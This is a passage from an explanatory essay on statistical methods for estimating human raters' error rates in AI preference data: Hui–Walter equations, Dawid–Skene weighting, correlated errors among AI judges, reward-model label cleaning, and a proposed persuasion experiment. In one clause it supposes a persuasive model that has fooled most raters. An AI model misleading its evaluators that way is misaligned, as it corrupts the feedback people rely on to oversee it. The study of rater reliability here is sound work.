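$$(\theta_1-\theta_2)\,J_{\text{naive}} = 0.24 \qquad (\theta_1-\theta_2)\,J_{\text{informed}} = 0.32$$

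Two unrelated sets of prescription verdicts would coincide on the warning $0.56 \times 0.58$ of the time, or about 32.5%. They actually coincided 44% of the time. If the raters' errors are independent, the extra 11.5 points arise because both kinds of rater respond to the truth. The same calculation gives 7.7 points for vitamins:

$$\theta_1(1-\theta_1)\,J_{\text{naive}}J_{\text{informed}} = 0.115 \qquad \theta_2(1-\theta_2)\,J_{\text{naive}}J_{\text{informed}} = 0.077$$

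Solving the four equations gives $J_{\text{naive}} = 0.6$ and $J_{\text{informed}} = 0.8$, with the warning right on 60% of the prescription questions and 20% of the vitamin questions. This puts the naive raters' error rate at 20% and the informed raters' at 10%, without anyone having checked the answers.

The equations have a second solution, in which both values of $J$ are negative. In it, the naive raters are wrong 80% of the time, the informed raters are wrong 90% of the time, and the warning is right on 40% of one set of questions and 80% of the other. This solution fits the table equally well, just as reversing both an agent's goals and its reasoning leaves its behaviour unchanged in Armstrong and Mindermann's proof. Hui and Walter exclude the second solution by assuming that the standard test is better than chance. That assumption is usually safe, but not for questions on which a persuasive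 model has fooled most raters.

Hui and Walter tried their method on two skin tests for tuberculosis, using 555 people from a school district and 1,322 from a study at a sanatorium. They estimated that the tests missed 3.4% and 3.1% of cases. Among 362 patients in the sanatorium study with laboratory-proven tuberculosis, the tests had missed 3.0% and 3.3%. The match is good, but this was an easy case because tuberculosis was so rare in one group and so common in the other that treating the standard test as perfect gave nearly the same results.

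### Which assumptions AI assistance breaks

*Evaluation of three 3ABC ELISAs for foot-and-mouth disease non-structural antibodies*, a study of tests for cattle, lists the method's assumptions. The condition must be more common in one group than in the other, each test must be equally accurate in both groups, and the tests' errors must be independent among animals with the same true status.

Hui and Walter considered independence reasonable for tests with unrelated bases, such as an X-ray and a blood test, but naive and informed raters read the same two answers. Suppose their error rates are still 20% and 10%, but both are wrong on 6 questions in 100 instead of the 2 expected under independence. The equations then give 15% for the naive raters and 4% for the informed ones. These figures look plausible, and the problem can't be detected from the counts, because six unknowns can fit six quantities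 exactly. If all the informed errors fell on questions that naive raters also got wrong, the equations would give an informed error rate slightly below zero, which would warn the developer.

AI assistance makes shared errors more likely, especially when the critic and the answer come from the same model. It can also violate the assumption that raters are equally accurate in both groups. For example, an assistant that is reliable on prescription drugs but not on vitamins will produce good verdicts in one group and bad ones in the other. *Evaluating Diagnostic Tests With Near-Perfect Specificity*, a paper on tests for cattle tuberculosis, warns that a single estimate would then be biased in opposite directions in the two groups. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) makes a similar point about AI judges, whose error rates can depend on what they read and so can't in general be carried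 over from one system to another.

The third assumption, that base rates differ between groups, still holds when raters have assistance. But the developer has to define the base rate by content, such as how often the warning is right. If the software shows the answers in random order, "the first answer is right" will be true half the time in every group, and the equations will have no unique solution.

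With a third kind of rater, one group of questions is enough. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* explains that three independent tests in one population give seven counts for seven unknowns. If two of the three rater groups use the same assistant, however, their shared errors can make them look more accurate than they are and the naive raters less accurate. Suppose the true error rates are 20% for the naive group and 10% for each assisted group, the warning is right half the time, and the assisted groups are both wrong on 6 questions in 100 instead of the 1 expected by chance. The calculation would then give error rates of 24% for the naive raters and 4% for each assisted group.

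Statisticians can add a term for dependence between errors, but Schoneberg, Kreienbrock and Campe (2021), in *An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis*, note that this can leave more unknowns than can be estimated from the data. Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, simulated 500 patients who each took five tests, four of them similar. Wrongly assuming independent errors biased the estimates. Treating the fifth test as perfect also biased them, and made the similar tests look at least 10% worse at correctly identifying healthy people. They recommend allowing for dependence even when researchers are unsure of it, since this reduces precision only slightly. Their simulation included one test whose errors were unrelated to the others', and a developer would need to find one too.

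### Many raters

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed a related method for groups of observers, such as several clinicians filling in a patient's record. A developer could begin by treating the majority verdict on each pair as the truth and counting how often each rater departs from it. The developer would then re-estimate the most probable answer for each pair, giving more weight to raters who departed less, and recount, repeating both steps until the figures stop changing.

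When there are two possible answers and a rater with error rate $e$ is equally likely to err either way, the rater's vote has the weight

$$\ln\frac{1-e}{e}$$

Raters who are wrong 10%, 30% and 40% of the time get weights of 2.2, 0.85 and 0.41, so the most accurate rater outvotes the other two combined.

This improves on a simple majority if the raters' errors are unrelated. Suppose instead that nine naive raters all believe the same reassuring falsehood on 15 of 100 questions and are right on the rest, while a pharmacist is right on all 100. In the first count, the pharmacist disagrees with the majority 15 times and the others never do. Reweighting the votes strengthens the majority further, and the method ends up estimating a 15% error rate for the pharmacist and 0% for everyone else.

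AI judges show how large the problem can be. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families label 1,000 pairs of sentences and compared them with the majority label of 100 people. The panel's majority was right 72% of the time, though a simulation with independent errors predicted about 94%. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, where independence would predict fewer than one. If $k$ judges' errors have an average correlation of $\bar\phi$, their votes are worth

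$$\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}$$

independent ones. Here $\bar\phi$ was 0.39, so nine judges were worth 2.2, and no number of similar judges could be worth more than about 2.6. Dawid and Skene's method and weighting by accuracy closed at most 11% of the gap, even when Kohli gave them the right answers. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, found that 32 judges were still worth only about two votes by the same measure. Human raters probably share fewer errors than this, but raters who all consult one assistant will move in the same direction.

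### Reward models as the reference

A developer can also use reward models to look for naive raters' mistakes, since the models can score every pair at little cost. *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?* (Yeh, Tao and colleagues, 2024) compared the scores of eight leading reward models with the human choices in Anthropic-HH, a widely used public set of choices between AI answers. On 7% of the pairs, none of the eight models agreed with the human, and on another 19%, only one to three did.

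Three annotators then examined 40 pairs from each of four levels of agreement. Where all eight models and most of the annotators rejected the original choice, Yeh and colleagues attributed 64% of the cases to plain mislabelling. In one pair, a user asked what to buy a dog for Christmas, and the original rater preferred a response that said to ask the dog what it needed over one that suggested a bed and toys. That looks like a mistake, though the rater may have preferred the response because it was funny.

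Yeh and colleagues flipped every label that none of the reward models agreed with and removed the groups of pairs in which both answers were often bad. GPT-4o judged a model trained on the cleaned data to be at least as good as one trained on the original data in 77 of 100 comparisons. The model trained on the cleaned data also predicted 83% of the choices in its test set, up from 72%, but the two models had different test sets, and labels that reward models have cleaned are naturally easier to predict. They acknowledge that their reward models may not match true human preferences.

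Reward models learn from earlier verdicts, so they can't independently check the kind of rater who gave those verdicts. *RLTHF* (2025) trained a reward model on a full set of human labels and went as far as flipping every label that the model disagreed with, which was 25% of Anthropic-HH and 20% of a set of summaries. Training on the flipped labels gave better results, and the paper infers that the flips corrected more labels than they spoiled. But a reward model trained this way favours whatever most raters favoured, so the flips may also have erased careful minority verdicts.

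A developer also can't rely on a reward model to reveal that its own training labels are bad. Wu had to randomly swap one-sixth of the labels for one reward model, and one-third for another, to halve the gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers. The models' accuracy did not fall in proportion to that gap, and they relied more on answer length as the errors increased.

*Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) tested 13 ways of cleaning preference data on four datasets and found that removing suspect pairs generally worked better than reversing their labels. On one safety dataset, the trained system's average score from a separate reward model was 8.5 when the researchers removed pairs whose labels conflicted with a majority of six reward models, 3.2 when they flipped those labels, and 6.3 when they did no cleaning. They found that some of the conflicting labels had been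 right and that many of the prompts were vague, such as a bare greeting. They had no ground truth, so they could not say what share of the conflicting labels was wrong. Their results suggest that when a naive verdict conflicts with a doubtful reference, dropping the verdict is safer than replacing it with its opposite.

The number of errors found also depends on who checks the labels. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (Song, Watson and colleagues, 2026) used a statistical screen to pick out 450 suspicious pairs from the test portion of Anthropic-HH. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro identified 191 labelling errors among them. When Song and colleagues added two models from other companies, at least two of the three models confirmed 118 errors, and all three confirmed only 38. Models trained to follow human preferences also disagreed with the human label on 87–95% of the unanimous cases, but Song and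 colleagues warn that AI models may share the same leanings.

### A study that could separate the readings

To tell whether a reversal is a correction, a new error or a changed preference, researchers need to vary what raters see and then ask them again. All raters would first judge each pair unaided and estimate any relevant probability, such as the risk of an interaction. The researchers would then randomly assign each rater to one of the first three conditions below and put all raters through the last two.

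| Condition | What raters get | What it can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Second look | The same pair with nothing new | That all the reversals are due to the new material |
| Accurate evidence | A relevant passage with no verdict | That good evidence makes no difference |
| Wrong material | A false passage, equally long and confident | That raters follow whatever they read |
| Delayed retest | The same pair a month later | That the change was only momentary |
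| Reconciliation | Both verdicts, with the chance to withdraw either | That the developer alone calls the first verdict a mistake |

The accurate passage would contain quotations but no opinion, the kind of help that worked best in Google DeepMind's fact-checking study. The false passage should match it in length, tone and number of claims. The researchers shouldn't adjust the false passage to persuade as many raters as the accurate one, because they want to measure the difference in persuasion. They should also describe the source of both passages in the same words, since *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) reports that people's evaluations of AI models reflect their expectations more than the models' performance.

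Suppose that 8 in 100 raters switch on a second look alone. Among raters who began with the wrong answer, 60 in 100 switch after reading an accurate passage. Among those who began with the right answer, 50 in 100 switch after reading a false one. Beyond the 8 in 100 expected to switch anyway, the accurate passage moved 52 in 100 toward the truth and the false passage moved 42 in 100 away from it, so the informed verdicts are hardly better than the developer's choice of passage. If only 15 in 100 had switched after the false passage, 7 more than on a second look alone, the developer could trust the raters' judgment of evidence much more.

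The researchers can't let raters believe for a month that a dangerous drug combination is safe. They could correct the false passage at the end of the first session, but the retest would then also measure the effect of the correction. Inventing the drugs would be better, as long as the raters know they are invented.

The probability estimates show whether a new belief can explain the switch, and the retest shows whether the new verdict lasts. Reconciliation should come last because it may change verdicts, and it should include some deliberately bad rules, like Nielsen and Rehbeck's.

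Estimating a naive rater's error rate still requires knowing the right answer to some of the pairs. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) corrects an AI judge's errors with a small set of labels from a trusted source, such as a human expert. For medical tests, the FDA suggests checking every disagreement and a random sample of agreements. Suppose naive and informed raters judge the same 1,000 pairs and err independently, at rates of 20% and 10%. Checking only their 260 disagreements would reveal 180 of the 200 naive errors. The other 20 are among the 740 agreements. Checking 100 of these at random would find about three errors, which scales up to roughly 20 across all 740, though an estimate from so small a sample could easily be off by a factor of two.

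Researchers have nothing comparable to check for the warm and curt answers. They could learn which passages changed raters' verdicts, whether the new verdicts lasted, and which ones the raters stood by, but no condition in the study would show that either verdict was an error.

The developer wouldn't learn this from the statistical methods. They could put counts of warm and curt choices into Hui and Walter's equations as easily as counts of warnings, and would often get an "error rate" for each kind of rater. The equations would then treat as the truth whatever leads both kinds of rater to choose alike, perhaps how lonely the question sounds. Li and colleagues distinguish recovering one hidden true label from matching the spread of human labels, and point out that disagreement among people need not be noise. If 60 raters in 100 prefer the warm answer and 40 the curt one, the developer can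 report that split for each condition without giving an error rate.
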